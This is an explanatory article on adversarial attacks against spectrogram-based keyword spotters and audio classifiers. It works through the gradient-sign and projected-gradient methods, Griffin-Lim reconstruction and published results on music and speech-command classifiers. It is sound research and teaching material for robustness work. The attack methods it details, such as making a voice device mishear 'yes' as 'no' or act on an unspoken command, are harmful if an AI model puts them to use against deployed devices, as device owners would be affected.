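# Adversarial perturbations of spectrogram-based audio classifiers and spoken-keyword recognition

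## How a keyword spotter turns sound into a spectrogram and a decision

A keyword spotter is a program that decides which word from a small fixed list, if any, someone has spoken. It lets a phone respond to "Hey Siri" or a smart speaker to "Alexa, stop". Most keyword spotters compute a spectrogram, a grid that shows how much energy the sound has at each moment and frequency, and then use a neural network to identify the word from this grid. An adversarial perturbation is a small, carefully computed change to the sound or the grid that can make the network pick another word while a listener still hears the original.

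Keyword spotters usually run on the device itself. *Speech Commands* (Warden, 2018) explains that sending every sound in a room to a server would cost too much and endanger privacy, so a small local program has to listen first, within the limits of a weak processor and a battery. *SpotOn* (Jabbeen, Kumar and Sen) describes the usual arrangement, in which the device recognises its wake word and a handful of commands such as "stop" locally and forwards longer requests to a cloud service.

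### From samples to cells

A microphone and its converter measure sound pressure at regular intervals, commonly 16,000 times a second. At that rate, a one-second recording of someone saying "yes" is a list of 16,000 samples, $x[0], \dots, x[15999]$. Each sample is a 16-bit integer between −32,768 and 32,767, which software usually divides by 32,768 to get a value between −1 and 1. The recording can hold frequencies up to 8,000 Hz, half the sampling rate.

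One spectrum of the whole second would show that "yes" contains a vowel and a hiss, but not which came first. The front end, the fixed computation that turns the recording into the network's input, therefore cuts the recording into short overlapping windows. With windows of 25 ms ($L = 400$ samples) that start every 10 ms ($H = 160$ samples), the number of complete windows, or frames, is

$$T = \left\lfloor \frac{16000 - 400}{160} \right\rfloor + 1 = 98.$$

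Neighbouring windows share 240 samples, so changing one sample in the middle of the recording alters two or three frames. The window length varies a little between systems. *Keyword Transformer* (Berg, O'Connor and Cruz, 2021) uses 30 ms windows with the same 10 ms step, which also gives 98 frames.

The front end then measures which frequencies each window contains. This is the short-time Fourier transform:

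$$X[t,k] = \sum_{n=0}^{L-1} w[n]\, x[tH+n]\, e^{-2\pi i k n / K}.$$

Here $t$ is the frame index and $k$ the frequency index. The weights $w[n]$ fade the sound out at both ends of the window, because an abrupt cut would add frequencies the speaker never produced. A common choice is the Hann window, $w[n] = \tfrac12 - \tfrac12\cos(2\pi n/L)$. $K$ is usually 512, with zeros added to each frame to reach that length. This gives 257 frequencies from 0 to 8,000 Hz, spaced 31.25 Hz apart.

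Each $X[t,k]$ is a complex number. Its magnitude gives the strength of that frequency in that frame, and its angle, the phase, gives the position of the wave within its cycle. The front end keeps only the squared magnitude,

$$P[t,k] = |X[t,k]|^2,$$

and throws the phase away, which is one reason why nobody can turn an edited spectrogram straight back into a recording. In the "yes" example, $P$ has most of its energy at low frequencies during the vowel, and then a broad patch at high frequencies, largely above 4,000 Hz, during the "s".

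Human hearing separates low frequencies more finely than high ones, and the mel scale imitates this. A common formula for it is $m(f) = 2595 \log_{10}(1 + f/700)$. The front end spaces 40 overlapping triangular filters evenly on this scale and adds up the energy under each:

$$E[t,b] = \sum_{k} M[b,k]\, P[t,k], \qquad b = 1, \dots, 40,$$

where $M[b,k]$ is the weight of frequency $k$ in band $b$. If the filters cover the range from 0 to 8,000 Hz, the lowest band is about 90 Hz wide and the highest about 1,000 Hz, so the whole hiss of the "s" falls into a few wide bands at the top. Forty is a convention. López-Espejo, Tan and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Spoken Keyword Spotting*, found between 20 and 128 bands in the systems they reviewed, and they conclude that accuracy hardly depends on the number unless the resolution becomes very poor.

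The last obligatory step is a logarithm,

$$S[t,b] = \ln\left(E[t,b] + c\right),$$

with a small constant $c$ that prevents the logarithm of zero. The result is a log-mel spectrogram of 98 frames by 40 bands, 3,920 cells in all. Someone who says "yes" twice as loudly quadruples the energies and so adds about 1.39 to every cell, which leaves the pattern intact. Equal steps in a cell now stand for equal ratios of energy: adding 0.1 to a cell means about 10.5 per cent more energy, whether the cell lies in the loud vowel or in the near-silence before it. In the near-silence that takes very little sound.

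Some front ends go one step further and compute mel-frequency cepstral coefficients (MFCCs), which summarise each frame by the shape of its spectrum:

$$C[t,j] = \sum_{b=1}^{40} S[t,b] \cos\left(\frac{\pi j (b - \tfrac12)}{40}\right).$$

The coefficient with $j = 0$ follows the overall loudness of the frame, the next few its broad shape, and the later ones finer detail. Keeping all 40 coefficients loses no information, because the transform is invertible, but keeping fewer smooths the spectrum. López-Espejo and colleagues explain that MFCCs became customary because they are nearly uncorrelated with one another, which suited older statistical models, whereas deep networks can exploit the correlations between neighbouring cells and do as well or better on the log-mel spectrogram. Both inputs remain in use, and engineers commonly rescale either one to zero mean and unit standard deviation before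 it enters the network, so a change of 0.1 in the network's input is not necessarily a change of 0.1 in the log energy.

### From cells to a word

The network is a function $f$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$. It maps the grid to one score, or logit, for each possible answer:

$$z = f_\theta(S), \qquad z = (z_1, \dots, z_N).$$

The softmax function turns the logits into positive numbers that sum to one, which engineers read as probabilities:

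$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} e^{z_j}}.$$

Suppose there are twelve possible answers and the recording of "yes" produces a logit of 6 for "yes", 2 for "left" and 0 for each of the other ten. The softmax then gives "yes" a probability of 0.96 and "left" a probability of 0.02, and the keyword spotter answers "yes". Only the differences between logits matter, since adding the same number to all twelve leaves the probabilities unchanged. The answer changes when another logit exceeds the one for "yes", so the gap of 4 between "yes" and "left" measures, in logits, how close the recording is to being misclassified.

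During training, an optimiser runs through labelled recordings and adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to reduce the cross-entropy loss, $-\ln p_y$, where $y$ is the correct word. In the example, the loss is 0.04, but it would be 4.04 if the label were "left".

### Google's Speech Commands

*Speech Commands* describes the collection of recordings used in nearly all published comparisons of keyword spotters. Warden, then at Google, asked volunteers to read single words into a web page wherever they were, using their phone and laptop microphones. Software cut each recording to its loudest second, which tends to put the word in the middle of the clip. A paid worker then typed the word heard in each clip, and Warden discarded the clip if that word did not match the label. Version 1, from August 2017, has 64,727 clips of 30 words from 1,881 speakers. Version 2, from 2018, has 105,829 clips of 35 words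 from 2,618 speakers. The words include the ten digits, commands such as "yes", "no", "left" and "stop", and extra words like "bed", "happy" and "tree", some of which Warden chose because they sound like a command or a digit.

Researchers use the collection for two tasks. In the 35-word task, the network must name the word in every clip. *Combination of Time-domain, Frequency-domain, and Cepstral-domain Acoustic Features for Speech Commands Classification* (2022) reports that the usual split of version 2 has 84,843 clips for training, 9,981 for development and 11,005 for testing. The 12-class task is closer to what a product does. Ten commands ("yes", "no", "up", "down", "left", "right", "on", "off", "stop", "go") each keep their own class. An "unknown" class covers the other 25 words, as *PatchDSU* (2025) describes, and a "silence" class consists of one-second pieces of background noise,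 such as running water. Warden's standard test set has equal numbers of clips in each class, whereas most of what a device picks up in a real room is silence or irrelevant talk. Even so, *Cumsum-Composable Phase Transport for Low-Cost Streaming Keyword Spotting* (2026) still uses the same twelve classes.

### Which networks do the work

Small convolutional networks slide short learned filters over the grid. They differ mainly in how they treat frequency. TC-ResNet slides its filters along time only and takes the 40 bands as 40 parallel inputs, which saves computation, but the network then has no built-in way to recognise a pattern that has moved up or down in pitch. Two-dimensional filters handle such shifts at a higher cost. BC-ResNet, which Kim, Chang and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Broadcasted Residual Learning for Efficient Keyword Spotting*, combines the two:

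$$y = x + f_2(x) + \mathrm{BC}\big(f_1(\mathrm{avgpool}(f_2(x)))\big).$$

The block first applies $f_2$, a filter along frequency that takes little compute, to the grid $x$. It then averages the result over all frequencies, applies a filter along time, $f_1$, and copies the output back to every frequency in the broadcast step, BC. The smallest model has 9,200 parameters and reaches 96.9 per cent on the 12-class task of version 2 of the dataset, and the largest has 321,000 and reaches 98.7 per cent.

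Keyword transformers use attention, the mechanism used in large language models. Berg and colleagues treat each of the 98 frames as one token, a list of 40 numbers, and add one learned token that gathers the information for the final answer. Each of the twelve layers computes, for every token, a weighted average over all the others, with weights computed from the tokens themselves, so the hiss at the end of "yes" can directly affect how the network processes the vowel. Their networks have between 607,000 and 5.4 million parameters. *Keyword Mamba* (Ding, Dong and Mao, 2025) replaces attention with a state space model, a recurrent method whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the input. The paper also lists the accuracies of earlier networks, and the following figures for version 2 come from that list.

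| Network | Kind | Parameters | 12 classes | 35 words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Att-RNN | recurrent, with attention | 202,000 | 96.9% | 93.9% |
| TC-ResNet14-1.5 | convolution along time | 305,000 | 97.43% | 95.43% |
| BC-ResNet-8 | convolution, both directions | 321,000 | 98.7% | 97.65% |
| KWT-3 | transformer | 5.4 million | 98.56% | 97.69% |
| KWM-T-192 | state space model with transformer parts | 5.2 million | 98.91% | 97.89% |

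These are clean accuracies, measured on recordings that nobody has manipulated. Warden's 2018 baseline scored 88.2 per cent on the 12-class task. Among the top systems, the gap between BC-ResNet-8 and KWM-T-192 is only about 26 clips on a test set of 11,005. *Hardware-accelerated graph neural networks* (2026) also reports accuracies of over 98 per cent for the best systems.

Other keyword spotters start from a large pretrained speech model. Wav2KWS (2021) fine-tunes wav2vec 2.0, which was trained on unlabelled speech and takes audio samples as input instead of a spectrogram. *Massive Open-Vocabulary Keyword Spotting* (2026) builds on Whisper-large-v2, an OpenAI speech recogniser that takes a log-mel spectrogram as input, and adds an image classifier to decide whether a keyword occurs. Its keywords come from an open list, with 16,062 entries in the largest test. Systems of this size do not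 fit on a battery-powered sensor, and their accuracy cannot be compared with the figures in the table.

Published accuracies also do not always hold for the copies of these networks that attack researchers use. Deng, Ye and colleagues measured clean accuracies of 95.5 per cent for BC-ResNet, 86.3 per cent for Wav2KWS and 99.7 per cent for a keyword transformer in *Time Shuffle* (AAAI 2026). The last figure is higher than any in the table, so their test clips probably differ from the standard set. Working out how many errors an attack caused requires the clean accuracy of the same copy on the same clips.

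### A clip and a continuous stream

A wake-word detector needs more than a network that can name the word in a one-second clip. Such a clip is already known to contain at most one word, located near the middle, but a device in a kitchen receives continuous sound with no marker for where a word begins.

A keyword spotter usually runs the clip classifier repeatedly on a moving window. If a one-second window advances by 100 ms each time, a "yes" that lasts half a second lies wholly inside five or six successive windows. López-Espejo and colleagues show two problems with simply taking the top answer from each window. Overlapping windows can report the same "yes" twice, while non-overlapping windows can cut the word in half so that neither half yields a probability high enough for a detection. A practical detector therefore needs another stage that processes the sequence of probabilities, for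 instance by suppressing repeats of the same word within a short time.

In Warden's tests, the baseline that scored 88.2 per cent on clips detected only 49.0 per cent of the words in a ten-minute stream. It labelled 46.0 per cent of the words correctly and 3.0 per cent wrongly, and raised no false alarms where there was no speech. Streaming also affects attacks. A perturbation that works on a clip with a known start may fail when the window falls 50 ms later, and it may have to change the predicted labels in several windows to change what the device does.

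### Adversarial examples and the size of a change

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) defines adversarial examples as inputs that an adversary designs to make a model err. That definition would include a recording in which somebody has dubbed "no" over "yes". The US standards institute NIST (2025), in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, adds that the altered input must resemble the original. In keyword spotting, the input must resemble the original to human listeners, so an adversarial example is an input with a perturbation that makes the classifier err while people still judge it as before. A "yes" that the network labels "no" qualifies if everyone still hears "yes", but not if the noise is so heavy that listeners can't make out the word.

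Listening tests are slow, so most experiments put a numerical limit on the perturbation instead. Write $x$ for the original input and $\delta$ for the perturbation, so that the network receives $x + \delta$. The budget $\varepsilon$ is the largest size that the attacker may use, $\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon$, and three measures of size, or norms, are common:

$$\lVert\delta\rVert_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

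The L1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes, L2 is the ordinary geometric distance, and L-infinity is the size of the largest single change. Adding 0.1 to each of the 3,920 cells in the "yes" spectrogram gives an L-infinity norm of 0.1, an L2 norm of 6.26 and an L1 norm of 392. Adding 6.26 to only one cell gives 6.26 in all three norms. The two perturbations are equally large in L2, although the first raises every energy by about a tenth and the second multiplies a single energy by more than 500. An L-infinity budget of 0.1 would allow only the spread-out change, and an L1 budget of 10 would allow only the concentrated one.

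A budget also means little unless the experimenter states what it applies to. A change of at most 0.001 to each of the 16,000 samples, on the scale from −1 to 1, has an L2 norm of up to 0.126. There is no fixed way to convert this into a change in the log-mel cells, because the effect on each cell depends on how much energy it already had. None of the three norms measures audibility.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters, for example because a manufacturer published the network or because the attacker copied it from a speaker's memory. A black-box attacker doesn't have the parameters, but might buy the same speaker as the victim, play it altered versions of "yes" and note which command it carries out each time. Deng and colleagues distinguish such query-based attacks from transfer-based ones, in which the attacker builds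 the perturbation on a substitute network and hopes that it also works on the real one. Jabbeen and colleagues reserve "black-box" for attackers who see only the chosen word and use "gray-box" when the device also reveals the probability of every keyword, while NIST counts both kinds of answer as query access. Here both are black-box attacks, but an attacker learns much more from the probabilities, which show whether a failed attempt at least made "no" more likely.

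A targeted attack must produce a wrong word chosen by the attacker. *Noise Flooding for Detecting Audio Adversarial Examples Against Automatic Speech Recognition* (2018) describes a "yes" that becomes "no", and Jabbeen and colleagues mention a smart lock that opens when its owner tells it to close. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong answer, including "unknown", which makes the device do nothing. With the logits from the example, an untargeted attack on "yes" has to close a gap of 4, to "left", while a targeted attack that must end in "no" has to close a gap of 6. A pure wake-word detector has only two answers, so the distinction disappears. The attacker can make it miss its wake word or wake when nobody has said it.

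## 2014–2021: changing the spectrogram and turning it back into sound

A neural network receives a log-mel spectrogram as a rectangular grid of numbers, like a small greyscale photograph, so researchers could apply attacks developed for image classifiers to spectrograms almost unchanged. Turning the altered spectrogram back into sound was harder. It has to be converted into a recording before anyone can play it to a device, and often no recording matches it exactly.

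### The fast gradient sign method

Training a network involves computing how the loss changes with each parameter. The same calculation, carried one step further back, shows how the loss changes with each cell of the input. Write $L(S,y) = -\ln p_y$ for the cross-entropy loss of the spectrogram $S$ with the label $y$, and

$$g_i = \frac{\partial L(S,y)}{\partial S_i}$$

for its gradient at cell $i$. If $g_i = 0.4$, raising that cell by a small amount raises the loss by 0.4 times the amount. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this gradient into an attack on image classifiers that needs only one such calculation.

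For a small perturbation $\delta$, the loss changes almost linearly:

$$L(S+\delta,\,y) \approx L(S,y) + \sum_i g_i\,\delta_i.$$

An untargeted attack tries to make this sum as large as possible while no cell changes by more than the budget $\varepsilon$. Each term involves only one cell, so the attacker can settle the cells separately. Where the gradient is positive, the best choice is to raise the cell by the full $\varepsilon$, and where it is negative, to lower it by the full $\varepsilon$. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

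$$\delta_i = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i), \qquad L(S+\delta,\,y) - L(S,y) \approx \varepsilon \sum_i |g_i|.$$

Take a patch of six cells and a budget of 0.2 per cell:

| Cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the loss | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0.5 | −0.1 |
| Change | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 | +0.2 | −0.2 |
| Contribution to the rise in loss | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

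The sizes of the gradients sum to 1.6, so the loss rises by about 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.32. If the cells hold natural logarithms of energy, each change of 0.2 means 22 per cent more energy or 18 per cent less. If the patch belongs to the recording of "yes" that had a loss of 0.04, the loss rises to about 0.36 and the probability of "yes" falls from 0.96 to 0.70, which still leaves "yes" as the answer. But a real attack can change all 3,920 cells, and their small contributions to the loss add up.

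For a targeted attack, the attacker computes the gradient with the desired wrong word $t$ as the label and moves against it, so that the loss for that word falls:

$$\delta_i = -\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\!\left(\frac{\partial L(S,t)}{\partial S_i}\right).$$

If the six gradients in the table were for the label "no", a targeted attack would reverse the sign of all six changes, and the loss for "no" would fall by 0.32. In the "yes" recording, that loss starts at 6.04 because "no" has a probability of only 0.24 per cent. A fall of 0.32 would raise the probability to only 0.33 per cent, so changing six cells would do little to make the classifier choose "no".

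The formula uses the sign of the gradient only because the budget limits each cell separately. Under an L2 budget, the best perturbation is proportional to the gradient itself, $\delta = \varepsilon\, g / \lVert g \rVert_2$. The six changes of 0.2 have an L2 norm of 0.49. Changes with the same norm but proportional to the gradient are 0.26, −0.13, 0.07, −0.20, 0.33 and −0.07. They raise the gain from 0.32 to 0.37, but two of them exceed the per-cell limit of 0.2. Several of the audio attacks below use this L2 form.

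Goodfellow and colleagues tried the method on images of handwritten digits, with pixel values between 0 and 1. When each pixel could change by up to 0.25, a simple softmax classifier misclassified 99.9 per cent of the altered test images, and a deeper network misclassified 89.4 per cent.

### Projected gradient descent

The linear estimate is reliable only close to the original input. After a large step the gradient may have changed, and a cell that helped the attack at the start may now hinder it. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, therefore took many small steps and recomputed the gradient after each one:

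$$S^{(k+1)} = \Pi\!\left(S^{(k)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_S L(S^{(k)}, y)\right).$$

Here $\alpha$ is the step size, and the projection $\Pi$ moves any cell outside the permitted range, $S_i - \varepsilon$ to $S_i + \varepsilon$, to the nearest value within it. A targeted attack replaces $y$ with the chosen word and the plus sign with a minus. With a single step of size $\varepsilon$, the formula reduces to the fast gradient sign method.

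In the six-cell patch, a first step of size 0.1 changes the cells by +0.1, −0.1, +0.1, −0.1, +0.1 and −0.1. If the attacker then recomputes the gradient and only the third cell's sign has changed, with a gradient there of −0.2, the second step returns that cell to its original value and takes the other five to ±0.2. If the signs stay the same, a third step moves the third cell to −0.1. It would also take the other five to ±0.3, but the projection keeps them at ±0.2. The one-step attack would have left the third cell at +0.2, where it was lowering the loss.

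An L2 budget needs a different projection. If the whole perturbation has grown to a norm of 60 and the budget is 50, the attacker multiplies every change by 5/6. In general,

$$\Pi(S+\delta) = S + \delta \cdot \min\!\left(1, \frac{\varepsilon}{\lVert\delta\rVert_2}\right).$$

Kurakin and colleagues called their version the basic iterative method and started it from the original image. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) described it as projected gradient descent and started it from random points within the budget. They attacked each of five images from 100,000 starting points. The runs ended at many different perturbations with very similar final losses. Mądry and colleagues took this as evidence for their conjecture that other attacks based on gradients alone would not find much better perturbations. Their experiments covered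 two small image collections.

Repeating the perturbation step made attacks on photographs much more effective. *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports that the one-step method caused errors on 63 to 69 per cent of images from ImageNet, a collection with a thousand classes. An iterative attack aimed at the class the network considered least likely caused errors on more than 99 per cent.

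### Why an edited spectrogram may match no sound

Both methods assume that the attacker can change every cell independently, which is true of the pixels in a photograph but not of a recording's spectrogram. Because the windows overlap, changing one sample of the recording alters the energy at practically every frequency in two or three frames, which amounts to 80 or 120 cells of the log-mel spectrogram. To change only one cell, the attacker would have to change many samples so that their effects on the other cells cancel.

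Some edits produce a spectrogram that no sound could have. For example, frame 50 covers samples 8,000 to 8,399, and frames 49 and 51 together cover all of those samples. An attacker can edit the spectrogram so that frame 50 is loud and frames 49 and 51 are completely silent, but those two frames can only be silent if every sample in frame 50 is zero.

Neighbouring frequencies also depend on each other. The fading at the ends of each window spreads a pure tone over about 160 Hz, or roughly five of the frequencies in the Fourier transform, so a tone cannot raise only one of them. *From Spikes to Speech* (2025) gives this spread and the overlap of frames as the two reasons why cells share information.

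Engineers call a spectrogram with its phases consistent if converting it to sound and back leaves it unchanged, a definition that *DiffPhase* (2022) writes as

$$X = \mathrm{STFT}\big(\mathrm{iSTFT}(X)\big),$$

where STFT is the short-time Fourier transform and iSTFT its inverse. Only a consistent spectrogram belongs to a sound. *Consistent ICA* (2020) explains by counting why most grids fail this test: a spectrogram normally has more entries than the recording has samples. In the running example, 98 frames with 257 frequencies each give 25,186 magnitudes, computed from only 16,000 samples. The grids that real sounds can produce therefore fill a very small part of the space of all grids, and an arbitrary edit almost certainly leads out of it.

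The log-mel spectrogram has only 3,920 cells, fewer than the recording has samples, so counting alone no longer rules out an edit, although the example of the loud frame between two silent ones still holds. The larger difficulty is that the log-mel spectrogram discards detail. Its highest band adds up the energy of about 32 frequencies, and any way of dividing the total among them gives the same cell value. Many recordings therefore share one log-mel spectrogram, and a program that turns it back into sound has to choose one of them.

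The phase is missing in either case. An attacker who starts from a recording of "yes" can reuse its original phases, but they may not match the edited magnitudes.

### Griffin-Lim reconstruction

*Signal estimation from modified short-time Fourier transform* (Griffin and Lim, 1984) presented the standard algorithm for finding a recording from a grid of magnitudes. The algorithm searches for phases $\phi[t,k]$ that fit the desired magnitudes $A[t,k]$, usually starting from random phases.

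Each round first combines the magnitudes with the current phases into complex numbers, $A[t,k]\,e^{i\phi[t,k]}$, and inverts the Fourier transform of every frame. This produces a short piece of sound $y_t$ for each frame. Where the pieces overlap they generally disagree, so the algorithm computes the compromise with the smallest squared error. In the form that *End-to-End Multi-Task Denoising for joint SDR and PESQ Optimization* (2019) gives, it is

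$$x[n] = \frac{\sum_t w[n-tH]\; y_t[n-tH]}{\sum_t w[n-tH]^2}.$$

Suppose two frames cover a sample with window weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The first piece has the value 0.08 there, which would fit a sample of 0.10, and the second has the value 0.12, which would fit a sample of 0.20. The formula gives

$$x = \frac{0.8 \times 0.08 + 0.6 \times 0.12}{0.64 + 0.36} = 0.136.$$

Neither frame gets the value it needed. If the disagreement came from the attacker's edit, the compromise has just removed part of that edit.

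The algorithm then computes the spectrogram of the new recording. Its phases are consistent with one another because they come from a real sound, but its magnitudes differ from $A$. The algorithm keeps the phases, replaces the magnitudes with $A$ and starts the next round. Griffin and Lim proved that the mean squared error between the desired magnitudes and those of the recording decreases with each round. The error may still settle well above zero, and it cannot reach zero when no sound has the magnitudes $A$.

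Griffin-Lim can also give a poor result when a matching sound exists. *Estimating a Signal from a Magnitude Spectrogram via Convex Optimization* (2012) describes experiments with signals of only 16 and 32 samples, in which the algorithm sometimes stopped at a wrong signal even though the researchers kept the best of ten random starts. *Generative adversarial network-based approach to signal reconstruction from magnitude spectrograms* (2018) says that the algorithm may never produce high-quality sound from an artificially created grid of magnitudes. An adversarial spectrogram is such a grid, so running more rounds does not always help. In practice, programs stop after a fixed number of rounds, and librosa, a Python library for audio, uses 32 by default in a faster variant of the algorithm.

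To apply Griffin-Lim to a log-mel spectrogram, a program must first undo the logarithm and estimate 257 magnitudes from 40 band energies. Errors in the estimate then carry over into the search for phases.

An attack can therefore fail when the spectrogram is converted back into sound, because the compromise between frames removes the perturbation. It can also seem to succeed when the rebuilt recording is so noisy that the network would have misclassified it without any attack. To separate the effect of the attack from that of the reconstruction, an experimenter has to put unaltered recordings through the same reconstruction and measure the network's accuracy on them.

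### The 2015 attack on music classifiers

Kereliuk, Sturm and Larsen (2015), in *Deep Learning and Music Adversaries*, faced the problem of consistency early on. They attacked networks that name the genre of a 30-second piece of music. They used GTZAN, which has 100 excerpts in each of ten genres, and the Latin Music Database, which has 3,229 tracks in ten genres. In the main tests, no artist appeared in both the training and test recordings.

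The input was magnitude spectra, without mel bands or a logarithm. The front end cut the music into half-overlapping windows of 1,024 samples, or 46 ms, and computed 513 magnitudes for each. A fully connected network, in which every unit receives all the outputs of the layer before, classified one frame at a time. A convolutional network classified blocks of 100 frames, about 2.35 seconds of music. The system averaged the probabilities over the whole excerpt to get its confidence in each genre. For GTZAN, the researchers added a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, trained on the internal activations of the fully connected network.

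The attack was a targeted form of projected gradient descent. The researchers chose a genre, and at each step they changed the magnitudes to lower the loss for that genre and set any negative values to zero. They then used a Griffin-Lim-style pass to make the result correspond to a valid sound. They combined the edited magnitudes with the phases of the original music, converted them to a recording, and computed the magnitudes of that recording. They found that one pass per step was enough in practice.

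A final operation kept the perturbation within a chosen signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), the strength of the original relative to the perturbation in decibels. For an original spectrogram $X$ and an altered one $Z$, the limit was

$$\lVert Z - X \rVert_2 \le 10^{-\mathrm{SNR}/20}\,\lVert X \rVert_2.$$

At the usual limit of 15 dB, the L2 norm of the perturbation could be at most 18 per cent of the original spectrogram's. If the perturbation was larger, the program scaled it down. This amounts to averaging the original and perturbed spectrograms, and an average of two valid spectrograms may not be exactly valid, so the guarantee is only approximate whenever the limit applies. The program repeated the cycle until the network's confidence in the chosen genre reached 0.9, or for at most 100 steps.

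In the first set of tests, the attacker chose the target genre at random for each excerpt, so a completely successful attack would reduce accuracy to about 0.10. In the second set, the attacker always targeted a wrong genre, required a confidence of only 0.5 and had practically no limit on the perturbation. Accuracies are averages over the genres.

| System | Attack | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Mean SNR |
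|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, with random forest (GTZAN) | random genre, 15 dB limit | 0.49 | about chance | 23.0 dB |
| Convolutional (Latin Music Database) | random genre, 15 dB limit | 0.63 | 0.41 | 15.8 dB |
| Fully connected (Latin Music Database) | wrong genre, no real limit | 0.63 | 0.03 | 37.8 dB |
| Convolutional (Latin Music Database) | wrong genre, no real limit | 0.63 | 0.21 | 9.6 dB |

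Fooling the fully connected network took perturbations with about 1.3 per cent of the original's norm, while fooling the convolutional network took about 33 per cent on average. On GTZAN, the attack used only the network's gradients and ignored the random forest that made the final decision, but the forest still did no better than chance.

Kereliuk and colleagues concluded that the convolutional network was more robust. The SNRs support this, but the accuracy of 0.21 is weaker evidence than it looks. The perturbation had no real limit, so the attacker could have replaced the whole excerpt with a piece from another genre. A successful attack therefore existed for practically every excerpt, and where the attack failed, the search had not found it. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues (2021), in *Indicators of Attack Failure*, treat such a result as a sign that the attack is stuck in a poor region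 of the loss. A better search might have closed much of the gap between the two networks.

The researchers also tried to make the GTZAN system classify each of ten recordings as every genre in turn, and succeeded in all cases but one. The mean SNR was 34.5 dB when they required a confidence of 0.5 and 26.8 dB when they required 0.9. For example, the perturbation that made the system label Jethro Tull's "Heavy Horses" as disco had an SNR of 42 dB at the lower confidence and 29 dB at the higher one. The researchers could hear the perturbations but judged the distortion very minor, with melody, rhythm, lyrics and instruments unchanged. For a Mozart symphony that the system labelled reggae, the visible differences were mostly at high frequencies. Retraining the networks on adversarial examples brought little or no improvement.

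### What survives the round trip

Kereliuk and colleagues enforced consistency during the attack. An attacker can also edit the spectrogram freely and convert it into sound at the end. The destruction rate, which Kurakin and colleagues introduced for photographs of printed images, can measure how often this conversion undoes the attack. It counts only inputs that the network classified correctly before the attack and wrongly after it, and gives the share of these that the network classifies correctly again after the conversion. If an attack changes the network's label for 80 recordings of "yes" to "no", and Griffin-Lim changes 20 of them back to "yes", the destruction rate is 25 per cent.

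Koerich, Esmaeilpour and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Representation Transferability of Adversarial Attacks*, changed the spectrogram and then converted it back into sound. They also used GTZAN. They cut the music into five-second segments and trained a two-dimensional convolutional network on spectrograms. The figures below come from a majority vote over each track's segments.

| Input of the 2D network | Clean | Fast gradient sign method | Basic iterative method |
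|---|---|---|---|
| Linear-frequency spectrogram | 75.84% | 17.35% | 11.58% |
| Mel spectrogram | 81.87% | 19.32% | 12.09% |

Koerich and colleagues got these numbers by feeding grids straight into the network. They did not feed the converted sound back into it, so the numbers do not show that any recording would have had the same effect.

They instead tested the sound on another network, one that takes audio samples as input. They rebuilt recordings from the linear-frequency spectrograms using the phases of the original music, so they did not need Griffin-Lim. The waveform network's accuracy was 78.29 per cent on unaltered music rebuilt this way, slightly higher than on the original files, so rebuilding alone did not reduce accuracy. Its accuracy fell to 27.91 per cent on music rebuilt from spectrograms altered by the fast gradient sign method. The perturbations therefore still worked after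 conversion to sound and on a different network.

It is less clear how much of the drop comes from the direction of the perturbation. The altered recordings had a mean SNR of only 14.6 dB, and Koerich and colleagues did not test random noise of the same strength. The basic iterative method did more damage to the 2D network but less to the waveform network, which it left at 33.35 per cent with quieter perturbations (an SNR of 20.2 dB). That would make sense if loudness contributed to the drop, although iterative attacks may also adapt more closely to the network used to compute them. Four listeners compared altered and unaltered pieces. On average they noticed a difference in every pair, and most described it as slight background noise.

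Koerich and colleagues left recordings made from mel spectrograms out of the test on the waveform network because Griffin-Lim made even the unaltered ones too noisy, with a mean SNR of 8.7 dB against the original music. The mel result of 12.09 per cent, the lowest accuracy relative to its starting point, therefore has the least evidence that it applies to sound.

Pintor and colleagues tested whether attacks on spectrograms of spoken keywords still worked after conversion to sound and back. They converted the Speech Commands recordings of "up", "down", "left" and "right" to linear-frequency spectrograms and trained a convolutional network that reached 99 per cent accuracy. They attacked the spectrograms with 200 steps of projected gradient descent, using a step size of 5 and an L2 budget of 50, and turned the results into recordings with Griffin-Lim. They then computed new spectrograms from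 those recordings and ran the same network on them. It classified none correctly, so robust accuracy and the destruction rate were both zero.

They do not give the network's accuracy on unaltered clips after Griffin-Lim, so reconstruction noise may have caused some of the errors, though it is unlikely to explain them all. If noise had made the four words unrecognisable, random guessing would still have been right about a quarter of the time. The score of zero suggests that the recordings still contained the adversarial perturbation.

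The experiment does not show whether people can hear the change. Pintor and colleagues state that people can still recognise the words perfectly, but they describe no listening test and give no SNR. They note that a budget of 50 suits linear spectrograms because the values cover a much wider range than those of images, so it cannot be compared with budgets for log-mel cells. The test was also easy for an attacker because it used four words instead of twelve or 35, and linear frequencies, which avoid the loss of detail in mel bands.

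*Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification* (Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues, 2019) provides stronger evidence for sound classifiers with mel input. The researchers attacked five networks that recognise 41 kinds of sound, such as a cello or a telephone. Four of the networks took log-mel spectrograms, and one took audio samples. The researchers perturbed the audio itself, which avoids reconstruction but requires gradients through the front end. DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which both search iteratively for the smallest change that alters the label, succeeded in at least 99.6 per cent of attempts on each log-mel network, at mean SNRs between 49 and 56 dB.

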